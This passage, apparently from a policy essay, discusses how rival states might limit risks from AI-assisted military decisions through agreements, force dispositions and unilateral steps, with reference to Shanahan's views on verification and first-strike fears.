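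Rivals could also agree to limits. The 2024 statement on nuclear launches shows that the United States and China can reach some agreement in this area, and Shanahan wants further official and unofficial talks. But an agreement to spend six hours on every AI recommendation would be almost impossible to verify, because satellite images can be used to count ships and missile launchers but not to check how long a general spent reading. Limits on where forces are deployed will therefore be easier to enforce than limits on how people use software.

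Such limits can also make it safer to decide slowly. Shanahan warns that if AI could track submarines and mobile missile launchers, governments would fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. A government whose forces can survive an attack has less need to respond within minutes. For the same reason, the two countries in the strait might agree to keep missiles and warships a day's travel apart, so that each would see the other coming.

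If the neighbour refuses, the minister's government can still do part of this alone. It could keep half the fleet beyond missile range when tensions are low, so that a midnight warning would threaten fewer ships and leave more time to think. But the ally across the water would see fewer warships in the strait, and might reasonably ask whether the others would come in a crisis.
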